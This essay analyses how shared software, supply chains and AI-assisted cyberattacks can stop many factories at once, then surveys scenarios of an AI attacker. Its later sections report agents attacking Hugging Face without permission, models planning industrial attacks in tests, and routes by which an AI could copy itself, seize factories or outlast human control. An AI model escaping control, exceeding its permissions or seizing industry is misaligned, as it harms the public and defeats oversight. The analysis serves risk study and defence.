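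A country cut off from Taiwan and ASML could use older equipment to make reasonably modern processors in fabs it already had. Almost every machine ASML has built still works, according to an ASML employee quoted by DHL. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which American pressure has kept from buying EUV machines, has made 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer several times with the previous kind of machine. This method is slower and wastes more chips. SMIC's chips went on sale in a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after TSMC began making chips of that generation.

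## Cyberattacks that stop many factories at once

A faulty computer program can stop factories on several continents in the same hour if they all run it. A bomber or a drone has to reach each factory it attacks, and a power cut affects only the area that depends on the failed lines. Moving to the Urals saved Soviet tank works from the German army, but distance doesn't protect plants that depend on the same server. It doesn't protect plants that share a supplier either, because a factory can't run without an essential part.

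### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose ten plants make the same product, and each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping during a crisis. If they stop for unrelated reasons, such as separate fires, the chance that all ten stop is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If instead all ten run the same program, and their only risk is a 30 per cent chance that somebody stops them all by exploiting a flaw in it, the chance that all ten stop is 30 per cent.

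On average, three plants stop in either case, but the risk of a shortage differs. If customers can manage with any five of the ten plants, unrelated failures cause a shortage about 5 per cent of the time, and the shared flaw causes one 30 per cent of the time. The shared flaw also leaves every plant running 70 per cent of the time, whereas ten plants with unrelated risks would all keep running through a crisis only 3 per cent of the time. A group of plants with a shared flaw can therefore look very reliable for years.

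Most real plants share some risks and have others of their own. Safety engineers often account for this by assigning part of each machine's risk to common causes. If a tenth of each plant's risk comes from a shared flaw (3 percentage points out of the 30), the chance of losing all ten is about 3 per cent, or roughly 5,000 times what it would be if the failures were unrelated.

Toyota has twice had to stop all 14 of its Japanese assembly plants for about a day because of a single failure. The first stoppage, on 1 March 2022, followed a cyberattack on one supplier of plastic parts, Kojima Industries. The second, in August 2023, happened because the servers that handled Toyota's parts orders ran out of disk space during maintenance. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way.

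### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike fault

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya reached Ukrainian companies through an update to their tax software. It made the data on each infected computer unrecoverable. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. The target was Ukraine, but the program spread to more than 60 countries within hours because foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. It even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The usual estimate of the total damage is 10 billion dollars, a White House figure that Breached.Company repeats.

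NotPetya disrupted 17 of the 76 port terminals run by the Danish shipping company Maersk, which took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Maersk had kept many copies of the directory that controls who can log in to its network, but the copies were connected to one another, and NotPetya destroyed all except one. That copy survived because a power cut had disconnected the office in Ghana that held it. During the recovery, staff took bookings by hand, and the chairman later said cargo volume had fallen by only 20 per cent.

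The American drug maker Merck recovered more slowly. NotPetya disrupted its vaccine production, and the company had to borrow doses from a US government stockpile to meet demand. The stockpile helped keep Merck's customers supplied while production recovered because it was outside the company's network.

The CrowdStrike fault of 19 July 2024 was an accident, but it spread in much the same way. CrowdStrike, an American company whose software protects computers against hackers, sent its customers an update that crashed the Windows computers that installed it and stopped them from restarting normally. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines, but it caused widespread disruption because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and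 banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

Technicians had to repair many of the computers one by one. A team of 50 technicians working ten hours a day would need five days to repair 10,000 computers at 15 minutes each. CrowdStrike had most of its customers' computers working again within a week. An attacker who sent out a similar update on purpose could also have erased the data, and the recovery would have been more like Maersk's.

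### Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British maker of Range Rovers, stopped its own factories when it shut down its systems worldwide. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), published on 2 September, reported that the shutdown was meant to limit the effects of an attack. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a loose group of hackers called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. The plants at Nitra in Slovakia and Solihull in the English Midlands had still not restarted in October, when JLR (2025) announced that its engine workers would be the first to return.

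Manufacturing restarted in phases from 8 October, and JLR (2025) reported on 14 November that production was back to normal. JLR took five weeks to resume production and more than ten to return to full output, although it reported no damage to its machines.

JLR gave priority to restoring the office systems that dealt with customers, dealers and suppliers, including its spare parts centre and the system for selling cars to dealers, which brought in cash. The attack cost it £196 million in direct expenses by the end of September. In the last three months of 2025 it sold 43.3 per cent fewer vehicles to dealers than a year earlier, partly because of the attack and partly because it was phasing out old Jaguar models (JLR, 2026).

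Suppliers were hurt more than those figures show. Many had working factories but nobody to buy their parts. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, found that the stoppage had harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. According to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack was the…*, the centre estimated the total cost to the UK at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, which could rise if the attack turned out to have affected factory control systems.

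Suppliers could have gone bankrupt while waiting for JLR to reopen, leaving the carmaker with nobody to buy from. The trade body SMMT held an emergency meeting with suppliers on 19 September. JLR normally paid them 60 days after invoicing. For the restart, it set up a £500 million scheme that paid them as soon as it scheduled production, up to 120 days earlier than usual. JLR also borrowed £1.5 billion with a government guarantee. Credit helped these firms get through the weeks until work resumed, much as a stock of parts keeps a factory running when deliveries stop.

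The attack had little effect on the whole economy. JLR's rivals were still making cars, and most drivers could wait for a new one. ONS, the UK's official statistics office, found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6 per cent in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. GDP fell by 0.1 per cent. Some of the drop in vehicle manufacturing came from commercial vehicle plants that were restructuring.

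| Event | What the sites shared | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Tax software, then company networks | More than 60 countries | Ten days for Maersk to rebuild its computers; much longer at Merck |
| Toyota, March 2022 | One parts supplier | 14 assembly plants | One day |
| Toyota, August 2023 | Parts-ordering servers | 14 assembly plants | About a day |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software | 8.5 million computers | Mostly within a week |
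| JLR, September 2025 | Company computer systems | Factories in several countries | Five weeks to restart, ten to reach normal output |

Moving factories would not have helped in any of these cases, even with more warning. The closest equivalent to a safe hinterland was anything that did not share the weakness, such as the disconnected office in Ghana or the vaccine stockpile.

Bombers could return to the Leuna oil plant as long as they had bombs, but a cyberattacker may no longer be able to use a software flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. The same fix works at every site, though owners have to install it. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had published a fix for one of the flaws that the malware used.

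### How a stoppage spreads to other firms

The best measurements of how a stoppage spreads through supply chains come from the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) compared the sales of firms closely linked to the disaster area with those of firms with more distant links to it, using a credit agency's records that covered about half of all Japanese firms and named their suppliers and customers.

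Firms with a supplier in the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly than they otherwise would have. The damage also spread from customers to suppliers, as it did at JLR. Firms with a customer in the disaster area grew 3.1 points more slowly. Growth was also 2.8 points lower among customers of the first group and 2.1 points lower among suppliers of the second group.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone would have cut national growth by about 0.1 points (2.2 × 0.046). Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate the full effect at 0.47 points. Without the links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the model gave 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage. Other economists have blamed much of Japan's slow recovery on the loss of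 electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Carvalho and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

The location of a shock matters as well as its size. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that an earthquake in the Tokai region, a centre of Japanese manufacturing, could take up to 2.17 percentage points off growth, although they put the chance of a loss that large at only about 10 per cent over 30 years. An attacker could choose to hit such a region, just as it could pick the critical sites in Ford's supply network.

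The damage also depends on how long the stoppage lasts. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) simulates a similar earthquake across today's car industry, with 9,330 Japanese firms. Disrupted firms never reopen in the simulation, whereas the plants hit in 2011 did, so it cannot show how much reopening would reduce losses. Recovery can be quick, as in 2022, when Toyota lost one day of production after a cyberattack on its supplier.

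### The gas Germany lost in 2022

A large shock can also do much less harm than people expect. In 2021 Germany bought 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. The head of the chemical company BASF had warned that a cutoff could destroy the whole economy, because factories that used gas would stop and their customers would run out of materials. Studies funded by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent of output.

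Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) found in *The Power of Substitution* that German industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent, while importers bought gas from other countries. Chemicals, glass and other energy-hungry industries cut production by up to 20 per cent, but total industrial output fell only slightly because manufacturers could import many of the missing materials. GDP fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Two of the three had helped to predict a loss of only 1 to 3 per cent, so they had a stake in the result, but the economy was clearly far from collapse.

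Their explanation is that even a little flexibility goes a long way. If firms cannot replace any gas at all, a 20 per cent cut in gas reduces output by 20 per cent. Economists measure flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in that case. With an elasticity of only 0.05, and gas making up about 1 per cent of the economy's costs, the standard formula is

output = (0.01 × G^−19 + 0.99)^(−1/19)

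where G is the share of the gas that remains. If G is 0.8, then 0.8^−19 is about 69, the bracket comes to 1.68, and output is 0.973 of its old level. The loss is 2.7 per cent instead of 20.

The formula gives a 36 per cent fall in output if half the gas disappears, and an 87 per cent fall if 90 per cent disappears. A little flexibility therefore protects an economy well against losing a fifth of an input, but poorly against losing most of it. Germany lost more than half its usual gas supply, but it replaced enough from other sources that its use fell by only about a fifth.

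Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that good policy was crucial, because the prediction assumed that high prices would still push people to save gas. Germany also had time to adjust. Moll and colleagues calculate that the country could have managed even if deliveries had stopped in March 2022, with storage about 25 per cent full at the end of the following winter instead of 65. But a March cutoff would have come at the end of the heating season, months before people needed much gas again. A factory that loses its ordering system has only until the parts beside the line run out, which may be a few hours.

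Gas from Norway or the United States also works as well as gas from Russia, but a car factory usually cannot fit another maker's seats or wiring. Even if it could, the other seat makers would be no help if the stoppage came from a program they all use, because they would have stopped too. The 2022 experience is therefore encouraging about attacks on one supplier of a common material, but much less so about attacks on software that many suppliers share.

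### Intrusion, stoppage and physical damage

News reports often use "cyberattack" for three events of very different seriousness. In an intrusion, somebody gets into a computer system without permission and may steal data. In a stoppage, production halts. In an attack that causes lasting physical damage, machinery needs replacement or major repair.

Intrusions are common, but stoppages are rarer. The security company Dragos counted almost 1,700 attacks on industrial organisations in 2024 by criminals who lock or steal data and demand a ransom. Waterfall Security, another security company, found about 70 attacks a year in 2023 and 2024 that had publicly reported physical consequences, usually a halt in production. That would be about one for every 24 ransom attacks, but the two companies count differently and many firms don't disclose short stoppages. Both companies sell protection against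 such attacks.

Only a handful of cyberattacks are publicly known to have caused lasting damage to industrial plants. Around 2009 the Stuxnet program, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In 2014 the German government reported that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks, where staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. In 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published video of a fire at an Iranian steel plant and claimed to have caused it. Each case involved a single plant, and Iran replaced the centrifuges within months.

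Damage is rarer partly because factories differ. Two plants may run the same office software, but to break anything, an attacker has to understand each plant's own arrangement of valves, motors and safety devices. Many safety devices, such as pressure relief valves and fuses, also work without a computer. Sites are less protected where many of them use identical equipment. In October 2026, hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, according to *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026). A wider wave of attacks across Europe followed in November.

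### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

AI reduces the work needed to learn how a particular machine operates. Staff at the security company Claroty told Sabin they had used AI to reproduce six months of research on the make of refrigeration equipment involved in the recent attacks. It took 28 minutes and cost about six dollars. Nobody has established whether the attackers used AI. A Claroty executive thinks the war between Iran and the United States has done more than AI to increase attacks on industry.

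Researchers at Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. They gave the models a goal and information about a target, and made 2,520 attempts to get a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 18 to 32 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36 per cent and the best American one in 5 per cent.

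Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the results. The models produced only plans, and in a real plant, out-of-date information, an alert operator or an independent safety device could defeat a good plan. However, Frenos used a simple setup and thought that better tools would have improved the scores.

Attacks in 2026 have caused limited stoppages. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers forced a British power station to shut down for four days, which did not affect the country's wider supply. In the United States, hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. American officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-written program against a device common in such systems.

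In early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

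On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers worked faster and more cheaply, and searched more thoroughly, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and the tools were easy to detect, though later ones might not be. Some attacks caused downtime, and others only gave the hackers a foothold (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). By December the agency's tone had become more urgent, as in its new post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

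Switzerland recorded five attacks by AI agents within a few days in November. In four of them, the agents broke into their targets' systems, including those of two operators of critical infrastructure, but the Russian-language trade site SecurityLab (2026) reports no serious outages and no known break-in to an industrial control system.

The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), is also mainly about intrusion. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The warning describes campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October that were largely automated, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that another federal agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving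 automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure. Neither source mentions factories that stopped.

The 2026 evidence points to more intrusions, a few stoppages and no confirmed lasting damage to machinery. But the number of skilled hackers has limited how many plants they could attack at once, just as the number of bombers limited the Allies, and AI is weakening that limit. If one in every 24 intrusions causes a stoppage, ten times as many intrusions would cause ten times as many stoppages, even if attackers learned nothing new. Whether AI systems could mount such attacks for their own purposes is a separate question.

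### What protects a factory

Factories and power grids can sometimes run without their computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. In 2019 a ransomware attack hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro across its worldwide operations. The company did not pay the ransom, and staff ran many plants by hand with printed instructions, though some production lines dropped to about half their normal output.

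Manual operation needs equipment with hand controls and staff who know how to use them. Companies have removed many of those controls to save money, and staff lose the skills without practice. Some plants are also far easier to run by hand than others. Staff can operate an electricity substation manually for days, but nobody could guide a wafer by hand through the thousand steps needed to make an advanced chip.

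Cutting connections between computer systems stops an attack from spreading. A company can permanently separate the network that controls its machines from the one that handles email and orders. The FBI also advises owners to set up systems that automatically disconnect affected computers, because AI-assisted attackers move faster than staff can react. But a false alarm could then stop a healthy factory, and a disconnected factory still needs orders and deliveries. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US east coast, shut its pipeline for almost six days after an attack on its business computers, although it had no evidence that the hackers had reached the pipeline's controls. JLR was in a similar position when it shut down everything. A company that knows in advance which systems it can safely cut off has less reason to shut down all of them.

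Backups shorten the recovery if they are out of the attacker's reach. Maersk's copies were too well connected, and Toyota's backup server had the same fault as the original. Factories need offline copies of their office files and of the programs and settings that run their machines, and technicians need to practise restoring them. A company with good copies of everything may still take weeks to recover if it has never tried to rebuild all its computers at once.

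Of these defences, only varied software directly changes the calculation for the ten plants. Suppose five plants run one program and five run another, and each program has a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten plants stop is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if they all run the same program. The chance that at least five stop rises to 51 per cent, because either program can fail. The owner accepts more frequent stoppages in return for a smaller chance that all ten plants stop, and also pays for two sets of licences, training and spare parts.

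CrowdStrike's update showed the benefit of using different software, since Apple and Linux computers kept working. But two programs may contain the same component from a third company, and a flaw in that component could affect both. The calculation also assumes that the two programs fail independently. Accidents would rarely stop both groups of plants in the same week, but an attacker who had found a flaw in each program could wait and use both flaws on the same day.

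## What an AI attacker could and could not do to industry

In all the attacks described so far, people decided which factories to hit. No AI system is known to have stopped an industry for purposes of its own, so the evidence about such an attack consists of scenarios, rough calculations and a few incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. The scenarios differ on how strong the attacker would be and how much warning there would be. In most of them, though, the AI ends up running the factories instead of destroying them, and moving a factory does little to prevent that.

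### Five accounts of an attack

The simplest account of an AI attack relies on the number of copies that could run at once. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Suppose that training takes 10^31 operations, and that one copy needs 10^15 operations a second to do a skilled person's work. A copy then uses about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so the computing used for training could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. None of them would have to be cleverer than a good engineer. If they worked together against people, they could earn money, hire helpers and eventually run factories and weapons. The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be only three million.

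In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a single AI system far more capable than any person. They argue that it would predictably win even though nobody could predict its moves, like a chess grandmaster playing a beginner. In their illustrative story, the AI releases an engineered disease but keeps people and industry going until it can do without them.

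*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the darker one, the American and Chinese governments let AI systems build robot factories in special economic zones because each fears falling behind. By 2030 the robots can run the economy, and the AI kills most people with engineered diseases.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a much weaker attacker, a military program that plans and carries out cyberattacks without supervision and whose owner loses control of it. They expect governments to aim such weapons at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small state might also want one to retaliate automatically if its government were destroyed. A program that escaped would presumably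 keep the same kinds of target.

Finally, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet.

| Attacker | Warning | Reach | Physical means | Need for human industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of skilled copies | Scattered incidents | Wherever AI systems work | Hired people, then robots and weapons | High until they control factories |
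| One superhuman system | Little that people would recognise | Worldwide | People, then machines | High at first, then none |
| *AI 2027* | Years of visible robot building | Worldwide | Robots that governments allowed | None by the time it attacks |
| Military cyber agent | Little or none | Connected systems | None of its own | Computers and electricity |
| Agent swarm | Little or none | Connected systems | None of its own | Computers and electricity |

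The two weakest attackers are the most like a bomber fleet, because they would damage industry and leave people to repair it. The stronger attackers would use human industry until they could replace it.

### The swarm warning and its critics

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, links the warning to an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part (Brenner, 2026, *AI Security Risks*). They were taking a hacking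 test with their safety filters off (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The incident is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of what they would do in ordinary use.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the forecast "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". He objected that Amodei had not explained how one swarm could break into so many different systems and keep control of them. The scenario also assumed that monitoring, separate networks and joint operations against botnets would all fail.

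Other critics pointed to the computers a swarm would need. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models running outside data centres, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety and thinks a model could copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait's point is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones, which run on much cheaper machines.

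Rob T. Lee, then at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, made a similar argument about cost. He later joined the industrial security company Dragos (Dragos 2026). An ordinary botnet runs almost free on hijacked devices, but an AI swarm needs models and computing. The owner of a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, and if the swarm uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee told Sabin that this was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

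The critics are probably right that no swarm will soon control the whole internet, but a swarm could stop many factories without doing so. CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded thousands of flights by crashing less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Martin's point about variety applies much less to such an attack. Lee's leash would still shorten the attack if the model's owner noticed it in time.

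### Four kinds of attack

An AI attacker could work only through computers, use drones or saboteurs inside the country, prepare slowly while people came to depend on it, or attack people and leave the factories alone. It could also combine these methods. The table applies the five conditions for relocation to each method.

| Attack | Warning time | Movable equipment | Transport | Hinterland | Limited attacker | Does moving help? |
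|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only | Fails | Holds | At risk | Fails | Partly holds | No |
| Drones and sabotage | Mostly fails | Holds | At risk | Mostly fails | Holds | A little |
| Slow preparation | Long, but easy to waste | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails in time | No |
| Attacks on people | Mostly fails | Holds | Short of crews | Short of workers | Unclear | No |

Equipment is no harder to move than it was in any of these cases, but there is rarely time to move it or a safer place to put it.

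### Attacks through computers alone

Warning time could be very short. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory, AI models took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a company's network to the network that controls machinery. By comparison, Moscow's ZIS truck plant needed a month to dismantle and load its equipment.

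The variety of industrial equipment has been the best protection against this kind of attack. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) thought that the distinct structures and proprietary communication protocols of industrial systems made them hard to attack, but warned that machine learning could change this. In 2026, the Booz Allen models met every objective in eight scenarios on unfamiliar systems. These tests took place in a laboratory, which is simpler than a working plant and has no operators trying to stop the attack.

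Critics of independent cyber agents expect them to be too brittle to cope with unfamiliar situations, especially if defenders feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to understand than a battlefield because standard protocols label the traffic, and that the NotPetya malware did enormous damage in 2017 without being able to adapt at all.

A drone or tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software does not, so a cyberattacker can keep returning as long as it finds new ways in. If a plant took five weeks to restart, as Jaguar Land Rover did, and the attacker found another way in every five weeks, the plant would never run, like the hypothetical pump factory. AI could shorten both the attacker's search and the owner's restart, so its effect on production would depend on which time fell faster.

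Moving the factory would change neither time and would add weeks of lost production.

### Drones and sabotage from inside the country

An AI system would be most limited in attacks that break machinery by force, because it would need people or robots near the target. Dubber and Lazar point out that a physical weapon depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and they compare a single rogue weapons platform to an industrial accident.

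Optimists add that supplies on this scale give warning, because people notice purchases, deliveries and strange requests. A rough calculation suggests that the risk of discovery depends heavily on how many people help. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that nobody does is 82 per cent with ten helpers and 13 per cent with a hundred. Ukraine's security service kept its lorry operation secret for 18 months, but that operation launched only 117 drones. An attack on a whole country's industry would need a much larger operation, or a few targets chosen very well.

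Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the research institute RAND, reached a similar conclusion about far worse attacks in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but thought it would be immensely difficult, and slow enough to give people time to respond. This is less reassuring about industry, because stopping a country's factories is much easier than killing everyone.

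Dispersal protects industry better than relocation does when the attacker has a limited supply of drones. An attacker with a thousand drones could send 37 to each of Germany's 27 main aircraft plants of 1944, but only one or two to each of the 729 small plants that officials planned. The advantage disappears if the attacker knows from the manufacturers' records which small plant is the only source of some part.

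Moving a factory helps a little, because an attacker that has spent months placing drones nearby must start again. The benefit lasts only until the attacker learns the new address, which every supplier and haulier will have.

### Slow preparation

An AI system could also do nothing harmful for years while companies gave it more and more of their work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this gradual loss of control as a separate risk from a sudden one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a form of it in which organisations in one sector after another come to depend on AI while their staff forget how to do the work. If 40 people at a plant know how to run it by hand, and four retire each year without passing on the skill, nobody will know how to do it after ten years.

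An AI without hostile aims could still cause a disaster through an ordinary malfunction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and permissions to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. Their argument assumes that AI will keep improving and that competition will keep pushing companies and governments to rely on it. The second assumption seems likely to hold in industry, where owners already automate to cut costs.

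Warning time is long in this case, but there is no obvious moment to act. Soviet officials wasted months even though they could follow the front line on a map. A company that hands its scheduling to an AI system one year and its maintenance the next sees only savings. Moving factories would not put them out of reach, because the system runs them from inside. New plants built by a government in a remote region would probably be its most automated, so they could be more exposed than the old ones.

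The limits on the attacker also weaken as it gains control of robots and factories. By the end of *AI 2027*, the AI has its own industry and does not depend on anyone else's. People would have to prevent this while they still decide what to build and who can switch it off.

### Attacks on people

In the worst accounts, the AI kills people with engineered diseases and leaves the machines alone. Defences against bombs or cyberattacks would not help, because the factories would be undamaged. The closest precedent is from 1942, when some evacuated Soviet plants stood idle for lack of workers although their machines had arrived.

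A factory can stop while most of its workers are still available. Suppose that a plant has 20 essential jobs, that two people can do each, and that illness keeps three in ten workers at home. If absences are independent, any one job has a 91 per cent chance of being covered, but the chance that all 20 are covered is only 15 per cent. With three trained people for each job, the chance that all 20 are covered rises to 58 per cent. Training more people for each job is therefore a cheap form of duplication compared with building a second factory.

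Moving factories would probably make matters worse. It would put thousands of families on crowded trains and into shared housing, where disease spreads easily, and take skilled workers away from plants that were still running. Small sites with their own staff would do better, but they would still need deliveries. Medicine, clean air and early detection of disease would protect industry more than anything managers could do with the machines.

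### Could an AI afford to wreck industry?

The most common reason for optimism is that AI depends on human industry. Robert M. Lee, who heads Dragos and is not the Lee who answered Amodei, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that "you cannot have an AI revolution without energy and infrastructure". Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and electric power. Vermeer and colleagues likewise think that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it could keep running without human maintainers.

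The timing calculation for factories also applies to the attacker. An AI can survive losing an industry only if its stocks last until it has a replacement. If a tenth of its chips failed each year without being replaced, it would still have 59 per cent of them after five years, which may be long enough to build a new chip factory. Electricity is a far tighter limit. A data centre's diesel generators typically have fuel for a day or two, and a power station needs gas, crews and spare parts. An AI that destroyed the grid before it had its own power supply would lose power within days.

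This makes attacking everything at once a poor plan for any AI that needs to keep running, but it is less reassuring about three other possibilities.

An AI might seize industry instead of wrecking it. Soviet managers moved their factories because Germany wanted to capture the country, and capture would suit an AI for the same reason. An AI that had taken over a car company's computers could keep the assembly lines running and change what they made. Human workers might not know, and as long as they came to work, the AI would not need to replace them.

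An AI attacker might also strike selectively, hitting arms factories and leaving alone the power stations that supplied its data centres. This would be difficult, because damage spreads along supply chains in ways that are hard to predict. Even Ford needed a model to learn which of its sites and suppliers mattered. An attacker that stopped a chemical plant might find months later that its data centres could not get coolant. But it might need to disrupt industry for only a few weeks.

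A patient attacker could build its own factories and power supply before it did any harm, as in *AI 2027*. That would take years, because even people with money and experience need two to five years to build an advanced chip factory, and a new power station or transformer can take as long. The construction would be visible, but in the scenario nobody stops it because the factories make money and governments want them.

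The dependence argument also assumes that the AI would try to survive. A military program built to retaliate might go on attacking the grid until its own computers lost power. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, expresses doubt that threats would deter a powerful AI that escaped human control, because such an AI might not weigh consequences as a government does. Dependence on industry would limit how long such attackers could keep attacking, but would not prevent the attack.

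### Defenders with AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, raised another objection in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. He argued that the scenario has the attacker's technology improve rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though it expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A society with that much biological knowledge should also be better at detecting and blocking an engineered disease, and the same goes for software. He concluded that spreading defensive technology widely would be safer than relying on one dominant AI power.

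His argument is strongest for software, because the defender can search a program before the attacker sees it. Suppose a control system has 200 flaws and the defender's AI tool finds 95 per cent of them, leaving ten. An attacker with the same tool will probably miss those ten too, but one with an equally good tool that misses different flaws will find nine or ten of them. Defenders should therefore search with several different tools, and should not rely on a single AI model that might itself be the attacker, since it could leave flaws unreported.

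International Business Times' *AI Will Make Cyberattacks More Dangerous* (2026) reports that Anthropic is sending models, researchers and engineers to companies that protect essential services. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. AI companies sell tools that make these attacks cheaper and tools that defend against them, so they have a financial interest in raising alarm, but the attacks that followed that autumn support the warning.

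Defenders must also install a fix after finding a flaw. A bank can do this overnight, but a chemical plant may wait months for its next planned shutdown. AI speeds up physical repair even less, because a better design program cannot make concrete harden in a day or dry a transformer's insulation much faster. Robots could add to repair crews, but if they share control software with the attacker's other targets, they could fail when the plant most needs them.

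### Switching off and restarting

If an AI system might seize industry, people need to be able to shut down factories and power stations in a way that no software can block. In 1941 Soviet crews wrecked the steelworks they could not move, so that the Germans could not use them. With a reliable off switch, people could keep an attacker from using a plant without having to destroy it.

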